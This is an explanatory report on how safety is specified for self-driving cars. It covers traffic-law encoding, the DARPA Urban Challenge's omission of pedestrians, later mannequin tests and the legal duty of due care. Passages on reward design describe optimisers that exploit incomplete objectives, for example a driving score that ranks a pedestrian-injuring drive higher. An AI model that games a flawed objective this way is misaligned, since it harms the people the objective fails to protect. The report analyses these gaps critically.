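# Specifying harm avoidance for autonomous vehicles: traffic-law compliance and the protection of people

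## What does it mean to specify safety for a vehicle that drives itself?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, while active, perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Engineers, testers and lawmakers use specifications to shape how it drives. Here, a specification means anything that defines what a system must do, such as a requirement, a traffic rule, a test or a score.

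Suppose an ADS is driving a car down a city street at 48 km/h, where the limit is 50. The car is in its lane, the light ahead is green and it has the right of way. Halfway between two junctions, where there is no crossing, a person steps off the kerb, much like the woman whom an Uber test vehicle killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car could drive straight into her without breaking any of the rules just listed. Whether it brakes depends on whether its designers also built in a requirement not to hit people, and whether that requirement covers people outside crossings.

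Traffic law protects pedestrians. The California provision quoted in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a marked or unmarked crosswalk to exercise all due care, and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. Away from crosswalks, drivers still have a duty of care, which is the general legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. But reasonable care is much harder to check for in software than a green light.

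### From the sensor to the brake

*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a notice from the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), divides the work of an automated driving system (ADS) into sensing, perception, planning and control. For the person at the kerb, these steps work roughly as follows. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, deliver raw signals. Perception software detects an object and classifies it as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car or a drifting plastic bag. Many designs add a separate prediction step, which estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.

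Planning often has two levels (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*). A behaviour planner picks a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or stopping, and a motion planner computes the exact path and speed. Control software turns the result into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

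Each stage works only on what the stage before it produced. The planner receives only a record of the person, as an object of class "pedestrian" with a position and a speed. A rule about yielding to pedestrians acts on that record, so if the classifier has mislabeled the person, the rule never fires and a log of the car's compliance will show no violation. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, list ordinary reasons why such records go wrong: a radar pulse that returns nothing, one object hiding another, and noise.

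### Where a specification enters

When a vehicle has no human operator, existing road rules offer what *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) calls an immediate source of specifications. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the law's demands into mandatory and prohibited behaviour. Engineers then translate each provision into a condition a computer can check. If v is the car's speed and d is the gap to the car in front, the speed limit becomes "at all times, v ≤ v_max" and a following rule becomes "d ≥ d_min".

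Manas and colleagues survey several ways developers can use such a formula. It can be a hard constraint that every trajectory the planner outputs must satisfy. If the rule can sometimes be overridden, breaking it can instead add a penalty that the planner weighs against others. The formula can also filter the available manoeuvres, for example by removing overtaking when the car enters a no-passing zone.

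The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. It is also a specification, because it determines which situations the other requirements must cover. A system designed for motorways in fair weather in principle needs no rules for snow or pedestrians, though it may start to rain and people sometimes walk on motorways. In an ordinary car, the driver notices when conditions become too bad. An ADS has to detect this itself, so Koopman and Widen argue that any definition of the system's safety should include enforcing the ODD.

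For systems that learn, there is also the reward function, the formula that scores behaviour during training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the arithmetic. Each step t of a drive earns a reward R_t, and the score of the whole drive is the sum

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

over its T steps. Training searches for the way of driving with the highest expected G. Planning engineers usually speak of cost, which is the same thing with a minus sign. Either way, a perfect optimiser is only as good as the score it optimises.

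Finally there are tests. Somebody chooses the scenarios and the pass mark, and a developer who needs the pass will build towards both.

### Conduct and results

Conduct rules cover how to drive, for example by keeping below 50, stopping at the line, and giving way to traffic from the right. A harm-avoidance requirement is about results, such as not striking or injuring people, whatever conduct rules apply.

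Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" only if it can travel autonomously both "safely" (to an acceptably safe standard) and "legally" (with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction). The section was still not in force in June 2026. A vehicle can meet one requirement and fail the other. A car that runs down a person while obeying every signal may have committed no infraction. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it computes that the junction is clear. Even if a study found that this prevents rear-end collisions and lowers total harm, the car would still be breaking the law by design, and its maker would be exposed to a negligence claim the first time it hit a pedestrian whom the sensors had missed.

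Harm-avoidance requirements already exist for cars with human drivers. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that a 2024 US standard requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph. They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph. NHTSA has since proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

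Engineers like conduct rules because they can check compliance without waiting for a crash. An onboard monitor can check at every instant whether the car is obeying the speed limit, using quantities the car already measures. The result is yes or no, and some notations also give a margin. Under a limit of 50 km/h, a car satisfies the rule by 3 km/h at 47 and breaks it by 2 km/h at 52.

Traffic law is only relatively easy to specify, though. Jian and colleagues point out that the legality of one left turn can depend on the signal, the road markings and the right-of-way rules together, and that provisions differ between cities and change on fixed dates. They broke four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each describing a single scenario. This is a lot of work, but it is a familiar kind of work, and a team can tell when it has finished a provision.

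Results are hard to treat this way, partly because bad ones are rare. Even a system too dangerous to deploy will complete most drives without a collision, so one clean trip is little evidence of safety. Worse, the hazards may be heavy-tailed, meaning that there are a very large number of different dangers, each of them very rare. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can find enough of them before deployment.

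Results also depend on chance. If the car passes the person at the kerb at 48 km/h and she happens to stay put, nobody is hurt, but the pass may still have been reckless. A requirement about harm therefore has to be about risk, and somebody must decide how much is tolerable. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) distinguishes prescriptive requirements, which fix how the system should behave, from risk-based tests, in which the assessor weighs how likely a failure is and how severe it would be.

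Whether a car avoids collisions depends partly on other people. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at some future time. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with traffic on both sides, cannot meet that definition, because a neighbour may swerve. Only a car that stays in the parking lot can. Designers therefore tend to weaken the goal from "no collisions" to "no collisions that this car causes", which requires a theory of fault. This is reasonable, but as Koopman and Widen note, allocating blame does not affect whether a loss occurred.

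Regulators have had the same difficulty. NHTSA warned in 2020 that a premature performance standard might use the wrong metric, miss critical safety factors and give an unreliable sense of security. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving only in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The following month, NHTSA announced a three-year consortium to gather data for the first American performance standards (the law firm Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026).

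### Three ways to leave a harm out

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, traces hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines relative to the design intent. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. On that view, a car that does exactly what its designers intended has not malfunctioned, even if it runs over someone lying in the road. A later standard, ISO 21448, added the missing category, which it calls "insufficiency of specification". The term covers several different failures that people regularly confuse.

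Safety rules sometimes permit harm. UN Regulation 152 governs automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans, and a car can pass its pedestrian test even if it hits the dummy, as long as the impact speed is below a set maximum. An amendment reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs lowered that maximum. Regulators allowed these impacts openly, and the choice is defensible because a slower impact generally does less damage and the regulation's stated aim is to avoid an impact or reduce its severity.

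Software can contain the same sort of concession. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a ranked list of rules in which avoiding collisions that are the vehicle's fault ranks above avoiding collisions caused by a third party. If the planner cannot avoid both, it accepts the collision caused by a third party.

Sometimes a safety rule doesn't cover a situation in which someone could be harmed. A rule that requires the car to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks neither allows nor forbids hitting someone who is crossing halfway down the block. Behaviour that looks cautious can also cause harm that the requirements don't cover. A robotaxi that stops in its lane when its software cannot resolve a situation avoids a crash, as its designers intended, but if it blocks a fire engine, people elsewhere may be harmed.

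Sometimes the rule is good, but the design or the tests don't cover a situation in which it applies. A car might be explicitly required not to hit any person anywhere. Koopman and Widen suppose that its training data contained too few people in yellow clothing. The system might then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker directing traffic, or even as a person. Tests have the same limit. The introduction to Regulation 152, reprinted in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft of *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), states that the regulation cannot cover all traffic conditions in the approval process.

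These problems call for different repairs. A permitted harm is visible in the text, and whoever set the threshold can defend it or change it. If the text is silent about a harm, someone has to find the gap by comparing the text with what happens on the street, and then write a new rule. A new rule would not help the worker in yellow, because there the developer needs different data and different tests. A single crash may involve more than one of these problems.

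### What an objective leaves out

Silence in a specification is a general problem for machines that optimise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) provides the usual wording, that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the other aspects. Its example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going round takes longer and the vase doesn't count towards its score. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room holds many things that a robot can break, and it may not be feasible to list them all. The paper suggests that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints", but nobody has written those constraints down.

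Knox and colleagues discuss the problem of missing attributes in scores for driving. If a score rewards progress towards the destination but omits the passengers' experience, the car may learn to accelerate and jerk in ways that make them miserable. The same reasoning applies to people outside the car. If a score measures only progress and lane position, a drive that injures a pedestrian can score the same as one that does not. If braking for her delays the car by two seconds, the drive that injures her scores higher.

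One approach from the standard textbooks is to specify how to measure outcomes and leave the means open. Conduct rules instead specify the means. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, might make driving calmer, but it also discourages the car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

A car may drive carefully around people even if its objective gives no weight to their safety. Jian and colleagues observe that most driving models learn their behaviour implicitly from data. If the data come from people who braked for pedestrians, the car may brake too, though no requirement specifies this. This protection is real but fragile, because without a stated requirement there is nothing to test the behaviour against, and later training can erode it without any check failing.

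Adding a harm-avoidance requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because that requirement can have omissions too. Koopman and Widen imagine automation that halves road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. This is possible wherever pedestrians make up no more than a quarter of those killed. For example, if 20 out of 100 people killed were pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 50 while pedestrian deaths rose to 40. That outcome would meet a requirement to reduce total deaths, since such a requirement doesn't depend on who is killed.

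## Why did the DARPA Urban Challenge test traffic law but not pedestrians?

A race's rules act as a specification, because teams that want the prize build their vehicles to meet them. Between 2004 and 2007, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran three races for driverless vehicles. The first two crossed the desert, and the third, the Urban Challenge, ran through mock city streets. The desert rules barely covered traffic law, but they required vehicles to avoid anything in their way, which DARPA warned might include people. In the Urban Challenge, officials judged the vehicles on California's driving rules and still counted collisions against them, but DARPA kept pedestrians out of the test.

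### The desert rules

In a February 2003 draft for the first race, DARPA told contestants that they need not obey traffic signs, signals, conventions or rules. The organisers would try to clear other motor vehicles from the route but could not guarantee it, so they asked for "adequate collision avoidance".

The fuller rules that DARPA issued that April listed humans, stray traffic and other obstacles among the things a vehicle might meet. Designs had to be able to avoid collisions with any obstacle on the route, moving or static, and could not rely on crushing it or pushing it aside. As an example of a prohibited design, the rules described an enormous vehicle that drives in a straight line and breaks whatever is in its path, which a team told only to reach Las Vegas quickly might well have built.

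The rules also disqualified any team that intentionally damaged other people's property. Damage counted as intentional if the team could have foreseen it and failed to prevent it, unless it was minor and unavoidable. This standard is close to ordinary legal negligence, but it covered only property. There were few rules about conduct, though a vehicle that broke a posted speed limit or crossed the edge of the route faced disqualification.

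The 2004 specification had a broad requirement to avoid harm and very little about how to drive. But DARPA planned to clear the route, so a vehicle would meet a person only by accident, and the race would reveal little about how vehicles behaved around people. In practice, other equipment protected people: a siren of at least 119 decibels at ten feet, flashing lights, a stop button within reach of anyone standing beside the vehicle, and a radio emergency stop controlled by DARPA.

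Few bystanders were at risk for long in DARPA's earlier races. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that the best of the 15 starters in 2004 covered about 7 of the course's 142 miles. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford's entry, Stanley, won at an average of 19.1 mph.

### Why the military wanted cars that obey stop signs

The report also explained that the races served a goal Congress had set the armed forces in its defence authorisation for 2001, that by 2015 "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". The text referred to remotely controlled technology, so a truck steered by radio would have counted, though people often retell this as a goal for autonomous vehicles. DARPA itself decided to spend its prize money on vehicles that drive themselves.

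DARPA chose the 2005 route to represent military resupply missions, and said the finishers had shown that autonomous vehicles could cover rugged ground at militarily relevant speeds and distances. It added that future missions would need vehicles able to work close to "mounted and dismounted personnel" in places such as cities. Dismounted personnel are soldiers on foot, so by March 2006 DARPA already considered working near people on foot an unsolved problem.

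Less than two months later, DARPA (2006) announced the Urban Challenge. Vehicles would carry out simulated supply missions over 60 miles of mock city in under six hours, obeying traffic laws as they merged, went round traffic circles and crossed busy junctions. DARPA gave a military reason, saying that plans for autonomous ground vehicles depended on safe operation in traffic. A supply truck that doesn't stop at the line and wait its turn, as other drivers expect, may never reach its destination.

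### What the judges scored in 2007

Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 reached an eight-day qualifying event and 11 reached the final. Both took place at a former air force base in Victorville, California, which the military used to teach urban combat. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 DARPA officials judged the cars with the 2007 California Driver Handbook in hand.

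DARPA's Technical Evaluation Criteria set out what a vehicle had to handle. A blog post from that May, *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007), reproduces the headings, 31 in all, in four groups:

- Basic navigation: staying in lane, speed limits, stopping at the stop line, vehicle separation, passing, U-turns and, as item A.7, collisions.
- Basic traffic: precedence at intersections, minimum following distance and queueing.
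- Advanced navigation: obstacle fields, parking lots, replanning a route and driving without GPS.
- Advanced traffic: merging, left turns, emergency braking, defensive driving and traffic jams.

Each group after the first has the previous group as its first item, so the levels build on one another. Collisions are in the lowest level, before any traffic appears. Pedestrians, cyclists and crosswalks do not appear in any heading.

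The qualifying event covered these headings with three courses, which Beeson, O'Quin and colleagues from a Texas team described in *Multiagent Interactions in Urban Driving* (2008). On the first, the car had to merge into and turn across a stream of eleven human-driven cars moving at 10 mph. It received a penalty if it cut in too aggressively, but could wait indefinitely if it was too cautious. DARPA's director called this course the essence of the Urban Challenge. The second course tested parking and avoiding static obstacles. The third had four-way stops, where the car had to work out who had arrived first, and roadblocks that forced it to turn round.

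DARPA judged the final on both speed and conduct. Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, at 1:43 pm, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss followed a minute later. Because the cars had started one at a time, the finishing order did not show which was fastest. DARPA officials spent the night reviewing infractions and run times, and Boss won.

The cars had to avoid crashes as well as obey traffic law. Caltech, whose team was preparing for the event, wrote that any collision or damage would mean automatic disqualification, while turning without a signal would cost time. Officials were more lenient in practice. Midway through the final, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet bumped sides at low speed as they tried to share a lane. Officials separated the cars and let them continue, and both finished. Miller, Campbell and colleagues from the two teams later reconstructed the accident from the vehicles' logs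 and found that robots and human drivers behave very differently at close quarters.

DARPA tested whether vehicles could avoid collisions, but Beeson and colleagues report in a footnote that the contest excluded pedestrians and anything else that might enter the traffic from beside the road. *Autonomous Driving* (2014), a retrospective connected with the German entry Caroline, agrees that the event took no account of pedestrians or cyclists, despite its name. DARPA's rules did list bicycles, along with carts and traffic barrels, among the objects a vehicle had to avoid, so a bicycle already in the road counted as an obstacle, but a child running out between parked cars was outside the contest's scope.

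Nothing in the Urban Challenge permitted a car to hit a pedestrian, but California's duty of care towards people in crosswalks never applied because there were no pedestrians. Of the three ways to leave out a harm, this is the one where the test never presents it. The teams knew in advance that they would not encounter pedestrians.

### A tracker built for lanes

The teams knew what the contest required, so they could build for it. The Texas car shows how the rules shaped the software. The team's first stated goal was to meet all of DARPA's evaluation criteria. It relied heavily on undergraduates and rewrote its software completely between July and October 2007, so it had good reason to skip whatever the contest did not require.

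DARPA gave each team a map file with the position and width of every lane and the location of every stop sign. The Texas software represented each lane as a chain of four-sided tiles. A spinning lidar on the car returned about a million points a second, and the software marked an obstacle wherever those points showed something at least 25 cm tall and steep enough, which would easily include a standing adult.

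The software then compared each obstacle with the tiles and classed it as in the car's lane, in another lane or off the road. The trackers dropped everything off the road. Beeson and colleagues call this the key insight that simplified the problem, and the footnote about pedestrians is attached to that sentence. The Texas team also simplified tracking by measuring each obstacle's speed only along the lane. Their tracker needed just one distance and one speed for the nearest obstacle in each direction, while a more usual tracker of the time estimated an object's position in two dimensions, its heading, and how both were changing.

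Assuming that other cars will follow their lanes works well, and there is a safety argument for it. Two vehicles on a bend may pass within a metre of each other, and a tracker that ignores lanes may predict a head-on crash. With the lane assumption, the software can carry on, as human drivers do. But the assumption depends on road users obeying traffic rules, so it fails when a person steps off the kerb.

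Suppose someone walks towards the road at 1.4 metres per second, starting 3 metres from the edge of the lane, while the car approaches at 10 metres per second. For the first two seconds she is off the road and no tracker follows her, while the car covers about 20 metres. Once she is in the lane she becomes the nearest obstacle, but the team smoothed its measurements over ten lidar readings, which delayed them by about a second, and the car travels another 10 metres in that second. A two-dimensional tracker could have predicted her path from the start.

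Junctions had a different weakness. To decide whether it was safe to cross or merge, the software estimated the time to collision as

t = d / v

where d is the distance along the lane to the nearest obstacle and v is its speed along the lane. The car waited for a gap of at least ten seconds. A car 60 metres away at 9 metres per second gives t ≈ 6.7 seconds, so the Texas car would stay put. A person walking straight across that lane has almost no speed along it. As v approaches zero, t grows without limit, and on this formula the lane counts as clear.

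The car had other defences. Its lane-following program stopped for anything close ahead in its lane, including a person. If the obstacle stayed there for several seconds, the car would look for a free lane and drive round it, as it would with a parked van. The car also had a low-level safety controller, which caused the team trouble at the qualifying event. DARPA had lined one side of the first course with concrete barriers to protect judges and spectators. When the car turned sharply beside them, the controller registered the barriers as obstacles in its path and halted the turn, so the team lowered the safety thresholds slightly. Other teams had the same trouble, and officials moved the barriers back a few feet before the second run.

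Beeson and colleagues report that their system did not distinguish vehicles from other objects or track obstacles off the road that might be on a collision course, and they conclude that the car could not yet deal appropriately with pedestrians crossing. Yet elsewhere in the same article they say the tracker met DARPA's requirements and was "therefore sufficient for most urban driving tasks". That doesn't follow, because DARPA had removed parts of urban driving from the test, as they note in a footnote.

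Excluding pedestrians made this design possible but did not require it. The Texas team was not among the eleven finalists, and a team that already tracked objects in every direction had no need to discard that information.

### Why leave people out?

DARPA's announcement and its account of the event don't mention pedestrians, but its precautions suggest that they were left out for safety. Staff laid more than four miles of concrete barrier. In the final, a chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed each robot, and a command centre could stop all the robots at once. The thirty human-driven cars on the course had professional drivers, safety cages, race seats and fire systems.

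These measures were justified, and the organisers could not responsibly have asked a volunteer to step out in front of the vehicles. By mid-morning officials had removed almost half the finalists. They stopped one, TerraMax, just before it would have hit an old commissary building, and another left the road and ended up in a carport.

Safety explains why there were no live pedestrians, but not why there were no dummies. DARPA could have had a mannequin pulled across the road on a rope without risk to anyone. Difficulty is the better explanation for leaving dummies out. Less than four years earlier, the best vehicle in DARPA's first desert race had managed only 7 miles of empty desert. The 2007 event was the first to mix driverless vehicles with each other and with human drivers on city streets, and DARPA could reasonably take one new problem at a time.

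The contest also left out traffic signals, as Beeson and colleagues note, which supports this reading. Stopping at red lights is central to traffic law, so DARPA was not simply putting the law ahead of people. A car cannot learn from a map whether a light is red or what a pedestrian is doing. Stop signs stay in place, and DARPA's file gave their positions, so a car could obey them without detecting them. The Texas team ran the qualifying event without camera-based vision. The Urban Challenge therefore tested the traffic rules that a car could follow using a map, along with its response to other vehicles, which lidar could detect.

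I would be wrong to treat the exclusion as free, though, for anyone who later wanted to use such a car among people.

To handle pedestrians, the Texas team would have had to replace the car's tracker and then recheck every behaviour that depended on it. The existing software discarded detections of people at the roadside before any rule about yielding could apply to them, and it didn't measure sideways speed. Some finalist teams took up the missing parts afterwards, and *Autonomous Driving* surveys five years of their research, focusing on what the Challenge had not explicitly included.

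### A mannequin behind a barrel

Later student contests included pedestrian tests. *Zeus* (2020), which describes the car that twice won the SAE AutoDrive competition, lists a Pedestrian Challenge among the four events of the contest's second year. The 2026 rules for the Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC), held at Oakland University in Michigan, include a section of tests for vulnerable road users, meaning people without a vehicle's protection (IGVC, *Official Competition Details, Rules and Format*, 2025).

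The vehicles are at most seven feet long and may not exceed 5 mph. As in 2007, the organisers keep unauthorised people off the track, but here a mannequin about six feet tall stands in for a pedestrian. The hardest test includes an event that DARPA had ruled out, an obstacle entering traffic from the side. The mannequin starts behind a barrel in the next lane. As the vehicle approaches at 3 to 5 mph, a judge rolls the mannequin into the vehicle's path and stops it there. The vehicle must halt between 5 and 7 feet away, wait until the judge pulls the mannequin back, and drive on.

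Two other tests put a standing mannequin in the lane. The vehicle must stop in one and change lanes in the other. A fourth tests only detection. The mannequin wears an orange construction vest, and the software has to pick out the orange shape on a screen. A program could pass by detecting orange objects, even if it couldn't detect a pedestrian in a grey coat.

The scoring is a poor measure of safety. A vehicle fails the stopping test if it hits the mannequin, but also if it stops more than 7 feet away, so halting 8 feet short scores the same as knocking the mannequin down. The organisers presumably want to see a controlled response to the mannequin rather than a chance halt. Each test is worth up to 100 points, whether it involves a mannequin, a parking space or a painted pothole. The mannequin appears in four of the 16 separate tests and in one of the 21 steps of the full course, which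 together account for 500 of the 3,700 points available. A team that ignored pedestrians completely could still earn more than 86 percent of the total, provided that its vehicle got past the mannequin on the full course without ending the run.

Teams may also repeat each separate test as often as they like and keep their best score. A vehicle that hits the mannequin nine times and stops correctly on the tenth attempt earns the full 100 points.

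## Does traffic law itself forbid hitting people?

DARPA's judges scored cars against the California Driver Handbook on a course without pedestrians. California traffic law itself protects pedestrians even when they cross in the wrong place. It forbids driving without proper care, but it doesn't forbid every collision with a pedestrian, because a careful driver may still be unable to stop in time. Engineers struggle to turn this requirement of proper care into software.

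### Conduct rules and general duties

A traffic code consists mostly of conduct rules, with a few general duties that apply everywhere. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state laws, has both. NCUTCD (2021), a US committee on traffic-control devices, circulated a text of the code for comment. In that text, section 11-502 requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian in a crosswalk if no traffic signals are working there, and section 11-503 requires anyone crossing elsewhere to yield to vehicles.

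Under those rules alone, a car would have priority over a person in the middle of the block. But section 11-504 requires every driver, "notwithstanding other provisions of this chapter", to exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian, to sound the horn when necessary, and to take proper precaution on seeing a child or an obviously confused, incapacitated or intoxicated person. Another section bans pedestrians from the roadway if alcohol or drugs have made them a hazard, but a driver who sees an obviously drunk person there still owes them extra precaution. Software that only works out who has priority would wrongly take less care around that person.

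The code treats speed similarly. It sets a 30 mph limit in urban districts, but section 11-801 also forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" given actual and potential hazards, and specifically mentions pedestrians.

States have adopted much of this. Arizona, where the Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, has a nearly identical duty in the Arizona Legislature's *Drivers to exercise due care*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Drivers to exercise due care* extends it to people on bicycles. In California, pedestrians also have duties. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21950* bars them from suddenly leaving the kerb into the path of a vehicle that is too close. Section 21954, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, covers people who cross outside a crosswalk and preserves the driver's duty of due care towards any pedestrian on the roadway. Police may not stop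 someone for crossing there unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision.

The principle dates back to at least the 1940s, when the California Supreme Court noted that an earlier statute made pedestrians yield outside crosswalks but did not prohibit them from crossing there, and that drivers still owed them due care. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty, also has a general rule that road users must avoid behaviour likely to endanger people.

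### A person crossing mid-block

In the example from the start of this report, a person steps off the kerb between two junctions while the car is travelling at 48 km/h, just under 30 mph. The car has the following obligations under the Uniform Vehicle Code.

| Provision | What it requires of the car | What the software has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (11-802) | Stay at or below 30 mph | Its own speed and the limit |
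| Crosswalks (11-502) | Nothing, because she is not in one | Where the crosswalks are |
| Crossing elsewhere (11-503) | Nothing, because she must yield | Where the crosswalks are |
| Basic speed rule (11-801) | Slow down if actual or potential hazards make that prudent | What may be out of sight, and which speed is prudent |
| Due care (11-504) | Take due care to avoid hitting her, and sound the horn if necessary | Where she is heading, whether she is a child or confused, and how much care is due |

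The conduct rules require almost nothing of the car here, and it could check them with a map and a speedometer. Everything that protects her is in the last two rows.

The basic speed rule can matter before she is even visible. Suppose she comes out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from a speed of v metres per second is

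d = 0.5v + v² / 14

At 48 km/h the car needs about 19 metres to stop, and it hits the pedestrian at roughly 28 km/h. At 40 km/h it needs about 14 metres and stops just short of her. Both speeds are under the limit, so a monitor that checks only the limit would pass both. Whether 48 km/h was "prudent" depends on the row of parked vans, the time of day and perhaps a school nearby. If it was imprudent, the car was breaking the law before she stepped out, and perfect braking afterwards would not change that.

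*Negligence Issue* (1993), a North Carolina jury instruction from the UNC School of Government, allows drivers to assume that others will take ordinary care and obey safety laws, unless something "gives or should give notice to the contrary". A person already walking towards the road without looking up would probably be such notice. The word "should" means that a driver cannot rely on the assumption after missing a warning that a careful driver would have seen. This is a problem for a car like the Texas team's in 2007, which discarded everything it detected beside the road.

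### What gets lost in translation

Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, worked through these difficulties for Dutch traffic law. Its rules are unusually well suited to programming. They are fairly few, fairly stable and mostly concrete, because drivers need to coordinate quickly, and they hardly ever depend on what a driver was thinking.

Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, a statute that ranks above these rules, forbids anyone to behave in a way that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes traffic. According to Prakken, the article covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and it also creates an exception to any specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous.

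Article 185 goes further than the American duties. If a motor vehicle injures a pedestrian or cyclist, its owner has to pay unless the owner can prove force majeure, roughly an event for which nobody could blame the driver. The victim does not have to show negligence or a broken rule. Courts rarely accept the defence. A technical defect does not count, which suggests that a failure in a car's perception software would not either. Common mistakes by the victim, such as cycling without lights or suddenly crossing the road, also do not count. If the victim is under 14, the defence can succeed only if the child acted with recklessness bordering on intent. Prakken concludes that, in practice, drivers should do everything reasonable to avoid collisions, and that courts very seldom accept that avoiding one would have been unreasonable.

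To show how the law might go into a computer, Prakken encodes three rules as a sample: drivers must keep to the right, they need not do so in a motorway traffic jam, and they must obey instructions from authorised officials. Each rule has its exceptions written out, in roughly this form:

- Keep to the right, if driving on a public road and there is no exception.
- There is an exception if, and only if, the car is in a motorway jam, or an official indicates otherwise, or …

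Prakken regards conflicts between traffic rules, the first obstacle people usually raise, as a largely solved problem. For example, a police officer may order a car to stop on a junction that drivers must not block, and Dutch law already ranks the officer's instruction higher. General principles, such as the principle that a specific rule overrides a general one, settle many other conflicts. Courts have to settle a few. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a driver who is reversing, changing lanes or making another special manoeuvre must give way regardless of the other priority rules.

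The dots at the end of the list are harder to program, because once a programmer writes "if, and only if", the software applies only the exceptions that are listed. Article 5 adds an exception to every rule, which for this one would be "or keeping to the right would cause danger". The software then needs a test for danger, which the statute does not supply. Prakken judges that classifying and interpreting clauses this general is too big a problem for rule-based logic. The sample leaves out both Article 5 and Article 185. An earlier attempt that Prakken describes, by Den Haan in the 1990s, covered only the rules on road position and giving way.

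Court decisions do not fill the gap. A program can learn from past cases if they are numerous, reasonably consistent and decided on a known set of factors. Dutch decisions on Article 185 meet none of these conditions. They suggest that drivers need to take more care near bus stops, crossings and obstructions, but they do not specify a speed.

Newer and larger projects face the same pressure. In 2026, Jian and colleagues drew provisions from Chinese traffic law that each cover a single scenario. That format suits a left turn at a signal, but a duty to take care applies in every scenario, including ones nobody has described, so a team would have to work it into every provision or handle it separately. The formulas that Manas and colleagues surveyed in 2025 also need a condition that software can evaluate, such as "v ≤ 50", and "drive with due care" doesn't provide one.

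Developers can train a car on examples instead of writing the condition down, but Prakken argues that they still need a formal statement of the law to test the trained car against. Without one, the law is specified only through the test scenarios, and nobody can easily tell whether those are complete.

Prakken more modestly suggests that developers need not define "danger" completely. They can choose a policy that is cautious enough to comply, ideally one that industry and government have agreed on. For example, a car might pass every stationary bus at no more than 20 km/h. This is probably the most practical approach, but it replaces a general duty with another conduct rule, and the bus rule would not cover a child who runs out from behind a lorry.

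Driving too cautiously can also break the law. Google once capped its test cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety, and Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 with a queue of traffic behind it. Prakken notes that driving this slowly would also have violated Article 5, which protects the flow of traffic as well as safety.

### Why obeying the rules is not a full defence

Someone injured by a car will usually sue for negligence. *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, 2019) explains that the claimant in an English case must first prove that the driver owed them a duty of care, which is rarely in dispute. The argument is usually over whether the driver fell below the required standard and whether that caused the injury. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines negligence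 as failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take in the same circumstances.

A driver can be at fault simply for breaking a conduct rule. In the United States, running a red light without an excuse generally counts as negligence in itself. Drivers who obey these rules can also be at fault. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) points out that a British driver who keeps exactly to the speed limit in bad weather may still be guilty of driving without due care. The offence depends on what a competent and careful driver would have done.

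Most drivers fall short of that standard on an ordinary day. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes a 1984 report by the New South Wales Law Reform Commission, which found that courts had stretched the requirement of fault so far in motor accident cases that it had lost much of its original meaning. Prakken reports that when two motor vehicles collide in the Netherlands, only a "perfect driver" can fully escape liability. Developers who train a car on average human driving may therefore be training it on behaviour that a court would call negligent.

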